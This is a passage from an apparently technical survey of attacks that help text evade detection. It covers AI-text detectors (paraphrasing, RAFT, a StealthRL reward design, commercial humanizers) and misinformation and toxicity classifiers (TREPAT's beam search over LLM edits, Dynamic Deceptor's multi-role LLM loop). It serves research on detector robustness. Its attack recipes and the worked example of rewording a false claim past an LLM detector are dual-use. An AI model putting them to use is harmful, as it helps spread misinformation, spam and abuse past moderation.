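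Shi and colleagues measured detection mainly by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one. A perfect detector reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. The table shows results on 100 news texts. DIPPER, a paraphrasing model from 2023, produced all the paraphrases except those tested on OpenAI's classifier, which ChatGPT produced.

| Detector and source of the text | No attack | Paraphrase | Substitution without queries | Evolutionary search | Searched instruction |
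|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT, GPT-2-XL | 84.4% | 35.2% | 25.9% | 3.9% | not tested |
| OpenAI classifier, ChatGPT | 88.8% | 80.0% | 69.9% | 43.4% | 54.9% |
| Watermark ($\delta=1.5$), GPT-2-XL | 99.4% | 94.1% | 91.6% | not tested | not tested |

DetectGPT did worst. After the evolutionary search, it rated nearly all the AI texts as more human than the human ones. On ChatGPT's texts, it scored only 56% even before any attack. At its own threshold, OpenAI's classifier detected only 30% of unaltered ChatGPT news texts and none after the search. Random replacement succeeded only 2% of the time against an older classifier trained specifically on GPT-2's output, but the search succeeded 68% of the time.

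The watermark was less robust than its AUROC suggests. At a 1% false positive rate, rewording cut the share of watermarked news texts detected from 96% to 35%. For LLaMA-65B's answers to questions, watermarked at the same strength, the share fell from 95% to 61%. The texts were only 100 tokens long, and longer ones would probably have been detected more often after rewording.

Wang, Feng and colleagues found the same order in a broader test where the attacker had no access to the detector. Averaged over their attacks, watermarking kept 99% of its original AUROC, fine-tuned classifiers 90% and likelihood-based detectors 60%. At the same BERTScore, replacing words with synonyms weakened detectors more than rephrasing whole sentences. The researchers suggest that a few very improbable words distort a likelihood score more than a mild change spread over the sentence. Heavier rephrasing by a model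 can make text easier to detect, because the paraphraser's patterns start to replace those of the original model.

Shi and colleagues had three people rate each of 20 texts per dataset from 1 to 3. For ChatGPT's news texts, the evolutionary attack on OpenAI's classifier lowered fluency from 2.79 to 2.49 and plausibility from 2.76 to 2.68. Neither rating measures whether the text kept its meaning. In one example, a statement that breast cancer most often spreads to bone became one about "bone cancer" spreading to bone. Shi and colleagues argue that spammers can tolerate imperfect text, which is true, but this argument is weaker for news articles and essays.

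They also propose a defence, which they did not test. Replacement words are often improbable under the watermarked model, so a detector could look for red tokens with unusually low probability. Wang, Feng and colleagues tested a related fix on DetectGPT by making it ignore the least probable tokens. Under an attack that inserted typos, this raised the AUROC of one version from 27% to 60%, compared with the original 85%. They did not report the same test for synonym substitution.

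### RAFT

*RAFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) improves how word-level attacks choose which words to replace, ranking them with a small open model instead of querying the target detector. One version picks the words to which this model assigns the highest probability, since they contribute most to a high likelihood score. GPT-3.5-turbo then generates replacements, which the attack filters by part of speech and tests on the target, as TextFooler does.

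RAFT changed 10% of the words in news texts written by GPT-3.5-turbo. This lowered the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker successor to DetectGPT, from 99.0% to 0.1%. The average across six detectors fell from 85% to between 13% and 15%, depending on the ranking model. Under the same limit on changes, Shi and colleagues' search lowered the average to 18%, and its output was less fluent than RAFT's by an automatic measure. The most robust detector was Raidar, which uses an LLM to rewrite the text and measures how much changes. Its AUROC fell only from 77% to between 60% and 70%.

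The LLM seems to have contributed little to the evasion. When Wang, Li and colleagues took replacements from a table of word vectors instead of an LLM, and kept the same ranking model, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was still 0.3%. An LLM may produce better text, but their evidence for quality is weak. Raters compared the altered texts with human-written ones, and of 396 responses, 185 preferred the human text and 182 had no preference. As the figures are reported, nobody preferred the altered text, yet Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the two are indistinguishable. In one of their examples, the altered text has President Reagan delivering "a dialogue" instead of a speech.

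They also retrained Raidar on altered texts. On news, this raised its AUROC under attack from 60% to 73% but lowered its AUROC on unaltered texts from 80% to 75%. The gain was modest, and it was against an attack the detector had trained on. In the 2018 work behind the evolutionary search, similar training made a sentiment classifier no more robust to new adversarial examples, although it learned to classify the ones in its training set almost perfectly.

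### StealthRL

Searching for replacements separately for every text takes many queries. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) instead trains a paraphraser in advance, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from 2025. The trained paraphraser rewrites each new text once, without access to the target detector.

Training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. For each AI-written text $x$, the model produces eight paraphrases. Each paraphrase $y$ earns

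$$R(x,y)=\bigl(1-p(y)\bigr)+0.1\,\cos\bigl(E(x),E(y)\bigr),$$

$$p(y)=0.6\,p_{\text{RoBERTa}}(y)+0.4\,p_{\text{Fast-DetectGPT}}(y).$$

The first term rewards evasion of two detectors, a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output and Fast-DetectGPT. The second rewards embedding similarity to the original. The program compares each paraphrase's reward with the average for its group of eight and shifts the model towards the paraphrases that did better. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Training makes three passes through 10,000 texts, with eight paraphrases per text each time, so the two detectors each score about 240,000 paraphrases. The attacker makes these queries during training rather than when rewriting a target text, and can use freely available detectors for them.

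Ranganath and Ramesh used the public benchmark MAGE as the test set, with 14,656 AI texts and 15,310 human ones. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human texts. Two of the four detectors were not used in training. These were Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models, and MAGE's own classifier. The mean true positive rate fell from 0.450 to 0.024.

| Detector | Used in training | AI texts caught, no attack | After ordinary paraphrase | After StealthRL |
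|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | no | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE classifier | no | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Mean | | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

Ranganath and Ramesh report an attack success rate of 97.6% over all the texts. The rate is about 95% over only the texts detected before the attack, assuming the texts missed at first stayed missed. Three of the four target detectors were weak, including a RoBERTa classifier from 2019 and Binoculars run on two GPT-2 models. The MAGE classifier was the only strong one, so its fall from 84.3% to 8.9% is the most informative result. It is also better evidence of transfer than the Binoculars result, because Binoculars relies on much the same signal as Fast-DetectGPT.

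These paraphrases preserved much less of the original meaning. Another model estimated how far the original and the paraphrase each implied the other, and the average score was 0.316, compared with 0.967 for ordinary paraphrases by the same base model. GPT-5-nano, a small 2025 model, rated the writing 2.51 out of 5, against 3.78 for the ordinary paraphrases. Embedding similarity differed far less (0.901 against 0.974). A drop of that size lowers the reward by 0.007, which is less than the reward gained by lowering the detectors' average probability by one percentage point, so the training did little to preserve meaning.

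Evading detectors may not require such poor text. On a smaller set used to choose the reward weights, the same weights gave a quality rating of 4.10, and three detectors caught an average of 5.0% of texts. Ranganath and Ramesh caution against comparing this run with the main one. They did not test watermarks or defences. A crude baseline that swaps letters for lookalikes did nearly as well as StealthRL, with 3.4% of texts caught, but an operator can undo these swaps automatically.

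A later attack of this kind, in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026), raised the evasion rate against a stand-in detector from 1.5% to 98.5% by simplifying the language rather than imitating more elaborate human prose.

### Base models and the first agent

Some models can evade detectors without being trained to do so. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model: the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the version trained further to be an assistant. Each was given the first sentence of human-written passages to continue. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave the base model's continuations an average 97% probability of being human, compared with 30% for the assistant's. The detectors apparently recognise the habits of assistants rather than machine writing in general.

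Xu and colleagues used a small amount of training to teach base models to recover human-written passages from GPT-5-nano's paraphrases of them. They then used the trained models as paraphrasers, applying them up to ten times in a row. On the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram, this balanced evading detection with preserving meaning better than StealthRL did, although the meaning drifted further with each round.

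None of these attacks uses agents. In Shi and colleagues' searches and in RAFT, an ordinary program makes the decisions, and the LLM supplies words or phrasings without seeing the detector's scores. StealthRL and the paraphraser from Xu and colleagues are each a single model. Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) do use an agent in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 requests passages from a base model and assembles its answers largely from them. This method cut Pangram's detection rate from 77% to 24%, at up to 30 times the cost.

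### Whether the facts survive

Companies sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Public leaderboards rank these tools by how well they evade detectors and by embedding similarity, neither of which would reveal a wrong date. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) wrote a program that extracts numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and quoted passages, then looks for each one in the rewritten text. They applied it to the output of 11 commercial tools from October 2026 and to that of an open humanizer, a single model with 12 billion parameters. They ran four versions of the open humanizer on passages from US federal agencies.

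| Detail | Altered or lost, range over 11 commercial tools | Altered or lost, range over four versions of the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | 2 to 13 of 56 | 5 to 7 of 247 |
| Names | 0 to 8 of 23 | 1 to 4 of 378 |
| Quoted passages | 11 to 15 of 15 | 12 to 14 of 18 |

Each commercial tool altered at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of these details were quotations, but most of the quotations were harmless cases such as sample phrases for a job application, and only 6 of the 15 were statements by named people. For numbers and names alone, the range is 11% to 58%, and ten of the 11 tools altered at least one in a fifth or more of the documents. The open model kept at least 97% of numbers and names, so a rewriter can preserve most facts. But it reworded most quotations despite an instruction in its prompt not to, and 13 of the 18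 were statements by named people.

Each commercial tool had only 20 eligible documents, so the figures for individual tools are rough. A second AI system audited the checker's 31 alarms and judged 26 correct. The checker also misses errors in which a number still appears but no longer refers to the same thing. For example, one rewrite changed advice to rest two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, and the checker passed it because a "2" appeared elsewhere.

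Across the 11 tools, the correlation between evading detectors and preserving details was −0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08. Tools that evade detectors better may preserve fewer details, but 11 tools are too few to establish this. Even the tool that evaded detectors least altered details in 55% of documents.

Wang, Zhu and Chen also compared detectors on 92 federal passages, each with a human original, an AI-styled rewrite and humanized versions. On the rewrites by two 2026 models, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT scored below chance before humanizing (37% and 39% AUROC). The prompt had asked for stereotypical chatbot prose, so the result may not hold for ordinary AI writing. Over all the passages, humanizing made the AI text easier for both detectors to recognise. Jev, a general-purpose model that was asked only who had produced the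 text, reached an AUROC of 86% on the humanized versions, against 65% to 69% for the four other detectors. But at a threshold of 0.5, it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

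## TREPAT's search over LLM rephrasings of misinformation

Someone who rewords a false story to get it past a detector needs the new version to keep the story's meaning. The InCrediblAE competition showed that word substitution often destroys that meaning, and an LLM that rephrases freely may change it too. After that competition, Przybyła and colleagues designed an attack called TREPAT, in which an LLM proposes new wordings and an ordinary search program applies only as much of them as is necessary to change the detector's label.

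### From a rephrasing to a list of edits

TREPAT first splits the text, because small LLMs tend to leave things out when they rephrase long sentences. It separates lines and sentences, then breaks long sentences at commas, colons, dashes and quotation marks. It breaks a sentence only if the resulting pieces are at least 60 characters long, because the LLMs lost the meaning of shorter ones.

An LLM then writes five rephrasings of each fragment. Its prompt specifies an ordinary edit, such as a paraphrase, simpler wording or a more formal style, and does not mention the detector.

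Most rephrasings change far more than necessary. TREPAT therefore uses the Wagner-Fischer algorithm, a method from 1974, to compute the Levenshtein distance between each one and the original, counting whole tokens instead of characters. Let $a_i$ be the $i$-th token of the original and $b_j$ the $j$-th token of the rephrasing. The distance between the first $i$ tokens of one and the first $j$ tokens of the other is

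$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1\\ D(i,j-1)+1\\ D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\end{cases}$$

where the bracket is 0 if the two tokens match and 1 if they differ. From top to bottom, the options delete a token, insert one, and pair two tokens, with a replacement if they differ. The program fills in a table of these distances and then traces the cheapest route back through it, which shows which tokens changed.

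Przybyła and colleagues give the example "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." Gemma 2B rephrased it as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." The cheapest route between the two replaces five words and deletes one. TREPAT merges neighbouring operations, which leaves three edits:

- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
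- "discontent" becomes "unease"

The middle edit replaces three words with two, which an attack that replaces single words can't do. TREPAT discards edits that only insert or only delete text. These often arise when the LLM has moved a phrase, and applying only half of the move would drop or repeat the phrase. It also discards any edit that affects more than two-thirds of a fragment or a third of the whole text.

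### Beam search over the edits

The three edits allow seven new versions of the sentence: three with one edit, three with two, and one with all three. Ten edits would allow 1,023, far too many to submit, so TREPAT uses beam search to follow only the most promising versions. It submits the versions with one edit, records how far each lowers the target's confidence in its original label, and keeps the best five. It then adds another edit to each of those five, again keeps the best five, and stops as soon as the label changes.

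Suppose a detector gives the food-prices sentence an 80% probability of being propaganda. The "surge in" edit alone might lower this to 74%, the "has caused" edit to 77%, and the "unease" edit to 62%. Combining "surge in" and "unease" might lower it to 55%, and all three edits to 48%, which flips the label. With only three edits, the search never has to drop a version. With ten edits, testing the ten single versions and the 35 pairs that include one of the best five takes 45 queries. An attacker limited to 50 queries therefore mostly finds examples that need only one or two edits.

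If TREPAT runs out of edits, the LLM rephrases the best version so far to provide new edits. This step is the only way the target's response reaches the LLM, so TREPAT is not yet an agent loop.

### The test

Przybyła and colleagues tested TREPAT on the four BODEGA tasks with a limit of 50 queries per text. At that limit, one account on a social network that allows 50 posts a day could attack about one text daily. They attacked a BiLSTM (a small recurrent network trained from scratch), BERT, and the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, all trained on each task.

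TREPAT's developers first compared six open LLMs from 2024, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, as the rephraser. The choice made little difference, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, did best on rumours and partisan news. They chose OLMo 7B because its development is unusually open. The best instructions asked for a style unlike the original's, informal for news and encyclopaedic text and formal for tweets. On partisan news, asking for an informal style instead of just a rephrasing raised the BODEGA score from 0.142 to 0.178, with nearly the same semantic similarity.

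The evaluation tested the full version of TREPAT and a simple one that submits the LLM's rephrasings whole instead of splitting them into edits. It compared both with BERT-Attack, a variant of it that picks words in random order instead of ranking them, and BeamAttack, the TextTrojaners team's beam search over single-word changes. The table gives the share of BERT's decisions that each attack changed, followed by its BODEGA score.

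| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random order | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, small edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 35% / 0.231 | 35% / 0.226 | 56% / 0.156 | 39% / 0.231 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 31% / 0.229 | 17% / 0.122 | 64% / 0.378 | 44% / 0.335 |
| Rumours | 320 | 5% / 0.027 | 6% / 0.029 | 17% / 0.099 | 14% / 0.118 |
| Partisan news | 709 | 0% / 0.000 | 11% / 0.073 | 30% / 0.265 | 19% / 0.172 |

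As in BODEGA's basic setting, some of these changes corrected a mistake by BERT. This matters little for fact-checking, where BERT was accurate. On propaganda its F1 score was only 0.64. (F1 balances false alarms against missed cases and is 1 for a perfect detector.)

TREPAT had the best BODEGA score in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and target, if we take the better of its two versions each time. The 15 include a tie with BERT-Attack in the table's first row. The exception was the propaganda task with Gemma 7B as the target, where BERT-Attack scored 0.250 and TREPAT 0.238. On its own, the small-edit version matched or beat every rival in 13 combinations, and the whole-rephrasing version did so in 12.

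### Text length and query budget

Much of TREPAT's lead on long texts comes from how its rivals use their queries. On a typical news article, BERT-Attack uses all 50 of its queries ranking words before it changes any. BeamAttack also failed on every article. Picking words at random avoids the problem, and this crude fix helps a lot against some targets. With random word selection, BERT-Attack changed 28% of Gemma 2B's decisions on news, compared with 23% for TREPAT's whole rephrasings. TREPAT still scored slightly higher (0.202 against 0.186) because its texts stayed closer in meaning to the originals.

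Rumour detectors were hard to fool with any of the attacks. In the BODEGA paper, Przybyła and colleagues suggest this is because a Twitter thread contains many posts, each with some clue to its credibility, so an attacker has to change several of them.

Both versions of TREPAT beat the rival methods on average across all tasks and targets when limited to 10, 50 or 100 queries. BeamAttack did better only with a limit of 250. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* that, without any limit, BeamAttack changed between 80% and 100% of a fine-tuned BERT's decisions on the same four tasks. With 50 queries, it had changed at most 24%.

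Fazla and colleagues also attacked InCrediblAE's adversarially trained RoBERTa model. Adversarial training hardly reduced the share of decisions the attack changed, which was at least 97% on every task except rumours (87%). But the attack had to damage the text more, and its BODEGA score on propaganda was 0.45, compared with 0.69 against BERT. They attribute BeamAttack's poor result with the InCrediblAE judges to its language model, which picks replacements for fluency rather than meaning. They suspect that the option to delete words explains much of the 30% of examples that made no sense at all.

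### More flips, lower score

On propaganda, TREPAT fooled BERT more often with whole rephrasings than with small edits, but the rephrasings scored lower. They changed 56% of BERT's decisions and scored 0.156, while the edits changed 39% and scored 0.231. The average score per successful attack was therefore 0.28 for rephrasings and 0.60 for edits. The rephrasings were less similar to the original text, with a semantic similarity of 0.54 and a character similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.71 and 0.82 for the edits.

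Leaving out the character score reverses the order. The share of changed decisions multiplied by semantic similarity is 0.30 for whole rephrasings and 0.28 for small edits. An attacker who doesn't care whether the new text looks like the old one might well prefer whole rephrasings, although their semantic similarity of 0.54 suggests that many of them change the meaning.

On news articles, whole rephrasings also changed more decisions, but this time they had the higher BODEGA score as well. The character similarity was 0.98 because a rephrased fragment is a small part of a 709-word article. So BODEGA's penalty for rephrasing depends heavily on how much unchanged text surrounds the fragment.

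### What two linguists preferred

Przybyła and colleagues also asked two linguists to compare 350 pairs of successful adversarial examples. The two texts in each pair came from the same original, one produced by TREPAT and the other by the strongest competing method for that task and target. The linguists did not know which method had produced which text.

| Task | Pairs | TREPAT preferred for meaning | TREPAT preferred for naturalness |
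|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 165 | 64% | 53% |
| Fact-checking | 100 | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 41 | 69% | 52% |
| Partisan news | 44 | 75% | 59% |

The percentages leave out pairs for which neither linguist had a preference. When both judged the same pair and made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness, compared with 50% expected by chance. The results for naturalness on propaganda and rumours are too close to an even split to favour either side.

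TREPAT clearly distorts meaning less than its rivals do, but the comparison doesn't show how often it preserves meaning, because a rewrite can beat a worse one and still distort the meaning. In 15 of the 16 settings, the rival was a form of BERT-Attack, which is prone to changing facts. In a sentence about Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth, BERT-Attack changed eight legs to six, while TREPAT kept the number but used an odd tone ("eight hooves!").

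The fact-checking examples are the worst written. In one, TREPAT called a film "an american 1986 american movie". In another, the claim was that the American football player Colin Kaepernick plays for the San Francisco 49ers, and the evidence stated that the team had selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT removed the team's name, which was the detail that supported the claim, and wrote twice that the draft had selected him.

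That example also shows that BODEGA's fact-checking task lets the attacker rewrite the evidence as well as the claim. Someone who posts a claim online usually has no control over the pages a fact-checker will consult, so TREPAT's fact-checking results are a poor guide to how well it would work against systems that find their own evidence.

TREPAT also has a weakness that older attacks don't share. LLMs replace crude or offensive language with euphemisms, which fit badly in the heated posts where misinformation often appears. TREPAT's filters remove most of these euphemisms, but that leaves fewer edits to try.

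### Larger targets and hidden scores

One might expect a larger language model to be harder to fool. The best BODEGA score that any of the attacks reached against each target gives only partial support for this:

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.349 | 0.231 | 0.306 | 0.250 |
| Fact-checking | 0.518 | 0.378 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Rumours | 0.184 | 0.118 | 0.148 | 0.150 |
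| Partisan news | 0.386 | 0.265 | 0.202 | 0.210 |

The tiny BiLSTM was the easiest target throughout. Among the pretrained models, BERT held up best on propaganda and rumours, and the Gemma models on fact-checking and news. Gemma 7B was no more robust overall than Gemma 2B.

The ranking also depends on the attack. In the earlier BODEGA tests, which had no query limit, the best targeted attack on fact-checking scored higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT. Przybyła and colleagues reported that attacks on Gemma in those tests were up to 27% more successful. Under TREPAT with 50 queries, Gemma resisted attacks better than BERT on the same task. Size alone therefore seems to be a poor predictor of robustness, at least for small 2024 models fine-tuned as classifiers rather than prompted as chatbots.

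TREPAT's beam search needs the detector's scores to choose the best five versions, but a social network would normally show only that it had rejected the post. The lack of scores should matter less when submitting whole rephrasings, because that method mainly depends on whether the label has changed. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) criticises attacks based on beam search for assuming access to prediction scores and for ignoring query limits. Only the complaint about scores applies to TREPAT. Przybyła and colleagues say they kept the requirement for scores on purpose, so that platforms could use the tool to test their own detectors but attackers could not use it directly.

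The TREPAT paper does not test defences. Wei and colleagues describe a promising kind, in which developers train a detector on several LLM-written versions of the same story, each in a different style, so that it relies less on style.

### Paraphrasing without a search

An attack that needs much less computation asks an LLM for one paraphrase and never queries the detector. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, measured its effect on 17 detectors, from decision trees to fine-tuned language models. They paraphrased about 10,500 true and false texts about COVID-19 with Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model, and with GPT and Llama models that they identify only by family. The table shows F1 scores for some of the detectors and the average for all 17.

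| Detector | Original text | GPT paraphrase | Llama paraphrase | Pegasus paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.939 | 0.918 | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.877 |
| Convolutional network | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| Support vector machine, weighted word counts | 0.921 | 0.908 | 0.896 | 0.864 |
| Decision tree, word counts | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.804 |
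| Average of all 17 | 0.894 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.842 |

Every detector did worse on every kind of paraphrase, but the largest drop in score was only 0.068, for the convolutional network on Pegasus's output. Das and Dodge also paraphrased the true texts, so part of each drop may come from false alarms. On their other dataset, LIAR, which sorts politicians' statements into six grades of truth, paraphrasing helped some detectors and hurt others. Most scored between 0.15 and 0.27 even at their best, not far above guessing, so the LIAR results are inconclusive.

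TREPAT's much larger effect does not necessarily come from its search, since extra attempts alone raise the success rate. Its whole-rephrasing version does little more than paraphrase repeatedly, and it changed more decisions than the small-edit version in all 16 settings. The careful search seems mainly to keep the text close to the original.

Das and Dodge also looked at measures of meaning. GPT's paraphrases had the highest BERTScore and Pegasus's by far the lowest on the COVID-19 texts. Pegasus may therefore have beaten the detectors partly by losing the content. High scores could hide changes as well. With $P$ and $N$ for the positive and negative sentiment that a separate model assigns to the human text ($h$) and the LLM's paraphrase ($l$), they define the sentiment shift as

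$$S=(P_h-N_h)-(P_l-N_l).$$

BERT correctly flagged one false text in which words such as "hoax" and "misinformation" made the tone strongly negative ($P=0.01$, $N=0.58$). Llama's paraphrase mentioned essential tips and verifying accuracy ($P=0.21$, $N=0.08$), and BERT classified it as true. The shift is $-0.57-0.13=-0.70$, where the minus sign means the paraphrase is more positive.

GPT's paraphrases of the COVID-19 texts shifted sentiment by more than 0.5 in either direction in 6.9% of cases and by more than 1 in 0.45%. BERTScore often stayed high despite these shifts, so it can miss them, though they affect a small minority of texts. Das and Dodge present sentiment only as a possible cause of the detectors' mistakes, since their evidence for the link is a few examples they examined closely.

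### What the detectors had learned

Newer LLMs can do more damage in one attempt. Mehdiyev (2026), in *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rewrite 1,000 fake articles from 2016 and 2017 once. Three LLM judges voted on whether the false claim had survived, and Mehdiyev kept the 906 articles that passed for all three rewriters. DeBERTa-v3-large, a fine-tuned classifier with 304 million parameters, fell from an F1 of 0.985 to 0.738 on Claude's versions. Since the real articles were unchanged, it must have missed roughly 40% of the fakes. A simple support vector machine based on word and word-pair frequencies never fell below 0.936.

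The judges passed at least 99% of each model's rewrites, but they may have been lenient, since two of them, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were also among the models being judged. The detectors had also seen only human writing in training, which matters because detectors can apparently learn to recognize machine style rather than falsehood. In *Cross-LLM Paraphrase Laundering* (2026), detectors on the WELFake dataset reached an AUROC of about 99% when LLMs had rewritten only the fake articles, but about 62% when the real articles had gone through the same rewriting. The effect was close to zero on another dataset, GossipCop.

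Style also affects prompted LLMs, which have no such training. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether articles were real or fake. For the attack, an LLM rewrote fake articles in the style of CNN or the *New York Times* and real ones in the style of a tabloid. On one dataset, the most damaging set of rewrites lowered Llama's accuracy from 87% to 37%, worse than guessing.

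Much of that damage may come from real news that looked fake. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues found that sensational or emotional rewrites did most of the harm and neutral ones very little. But Llama's accuracy was 37% on a balanced set, so even if it got every real article wrong, at least a quarter of the fakes passed as real. Across the attacks on this dataset, the models' confidence stayed near 95% when they made these mistakes, so an operator who sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would miss most of them.

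## Dynamic Deceptor's five model roles against prompted detectors

Sultana and colleagues published Dynamic Deceptor in November 2025 to attack two zero-shot detectors, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. The attacking side sees the detector's label after every attempt and revises the text accordingly. Singh and colleagues had tested prompted detectors on articles that an LLM rewrote only once, with no information about how the detector would respond.

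### One false claim through the loop

The attack uses five roles: the Target, the Reasoning model, the Red model, the Attacking model and the Similarity Checker. In the main experiments, a single LLM plays all five with different prompts, so GPT-4o attacks GPT-4o and Llama attacks Llama.

One published example starts from a statement in the LIAR dataset that the US congressman David Cicilline is responsible for a federal loan guarantee to Solyndra, a solar company that failed. The Target labels this false. The Reasoning model then generates a possible explanation: the Department of Energy made that decision, not a single member of Congress. The Red model turns the explanation into an instruction to rewrite the statement so that it keeps its meaning but no longer looks fake. The Attacking model then replaces "is responsible for" with "supported". The Similarity Checker rates the similarity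 of the two versions from 1 to 10, and the Target labels the new one.

The attack succeeds if the label has changed and the Checker's score reaches a threshold, which was 7 with GPT-4o as the Checker and 6 with Llama. Llama never gave a score of 3, 4 or 5, so any threshold from 3 to 6 would have had the same effect.

If either condition fails, the Reasoning model examines the new version and explains its findings. The Red model uses this explanation and the similarity score to write a revised instruction. The Red and Attacking models both keep a history of the exchange, so they can build on earlier attempts. The attack stops after eight rounds of feedback if it still hasn't succeeded. The Target therefore labels at most about ten versions of a text, whereas TextFooler needed hundreds or thousands of queries.

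The Solyndra example also shows a problem with the method. The reworded claim may deserve a different label, because supporting a loan guarantee is different from being responsible for it. Still, the rewording seems to have changed the Target's verdict, since the attack did not alter the speaker's party or record of false statements, which the Target could also see.

### Static Deceptor and PromptAttack

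Static Deceptor omits the Reasoning and Red models, so it uses less compute. The Attacking model gets the same general instruction for every text and, after each attempt, a standard message stating whether the label changed and whether the rewrite was similar enough to the original. It gets no guidance on what to change next.

Sultana and colleagues compared both attacks with PromptAttack, an older method that gives no feedback. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) lists its nine fixed instructions, three each for changing characters, words and sentences. They include introducing typos, replacing up to two words with synonyms, adding a meaningless username, and paraphrasing. The method tells an LLM the text's correct label and asks it for a new version that keeps the meaning but would get a different label. A filter then discards versions that differ too much from the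 original, as measured by BERTScore and, for character and word changes, also by the share of words altered.

PromptAttack's strongest form shows the model five examples of each kind of edit, runs all nine instructions, and picks the successful version with the highest BERTScore. In 2023 this form fooled GPT-3.5 on an average of 48% of texts it had originally classified correctly, compared with 43% without the examples. The tasks were general, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or recognising duplicate questions. Much of PromptAttack's success came from having nine attempts per text, since no single instruction came close to 43%. Without examples, swapping in synonyms worked 3% of the time, paraphrasing 10% and changing the syntax 12%.

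The same form of PromptAttack succeeded at most about 1% of the time against Sultana and colleagues' detectors, even with the filter turned off. They attribute this to the robustness of newer LLMs, but the texts had also changed. A film review can be a borderline case, whereas Sultana and colleagues chose blatant falsehoods and severely toxic comments, whose insults a typo does little to hide.

PromptAttack's near-zero result is still odd, because one of its nine instructions asks for a paraphrase, and Sultana and colleagues report in the same paper that ordinary LLM paraphrasing often neutralises hateful text. Some paraphrased tweets should therefore have passed the detector. The models may have refused the request or returned the text almost unchanged, but the paper does not discuss this. Without an explanation, PromptAttack is a doubtful baseline for how much feedback helps.

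### Success rates

The test used only harmful texts: 100 spam text messages, 300 messages from a second spam dataset, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments and 100 statements labelled "Pants on Fire" in the LIAR dataset. Before the attack, the detectors correctly labelled at least 87% of each set, except that Llama recognised only 69% of the false statements. Because the test included no harmless texts, it didn't measure how often these detectors raise false alarms.

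The table gives the attack success rate, counting only texts that the detector had first labelled correctly.

| Texts | GPT-4o: Dynamic | GPT-4o: Static | GPT-4o: PromptAttack | Llama: Dynamic | Llama: Static | Llama: PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 52% | 25% | 1% | 64% | 74% | 0% |
| Second spam dataset | 47% | 44% | 0% | 61% | 75% | 0% |
| Hateful tweets | 97% | 92% | 0% | 99% | 90% | 1% |
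| Toxic comments | 75% | 75% | 0% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| False statements (LIAR) | 65% | 63% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Sultana and colleagues also reported GPT-4o's results in a separate comparison of thresholds. There, with the same minimum score of 7, Dynamic Deceptor's success rate was 69% instead of 75% on toxic comments and 60% instead of 65% on false statements. Given that variation, the two attacks perform about equally on GPT-4o except on SMS spam, where Dynamic Deceptor fooled the detector on 51 of 99 messages and Static Deceptor on 25. On Llama, Dynamic Deceptor was clearly better on toxic comments and somewhat better on hateful tweets.

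Static Deceptor did better on both sets of spam when Llama was the target, but this lead is suspect. Sultana and colleagues read the results and found that many of Static Deceptor's rewrites were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, yet Llama's Similarity Checker had given them high scores. Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites kept more of the content, apparently because the Red model pointed to specific features to change. The paper does not report how many of the short versions were unusable, so the corrected success rates are unknown. It recommends using GPT-4o as the checker.

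Raising Llama's threshold from a minimum score of 5 to 7 lowered Dynamic Deceptor's success on SMS spam from 63% to 41%. Sultana and colleagues call the attack consistently successful across thresholds, which is fair for the other datasets but not for this one.

### What the extra roles buy

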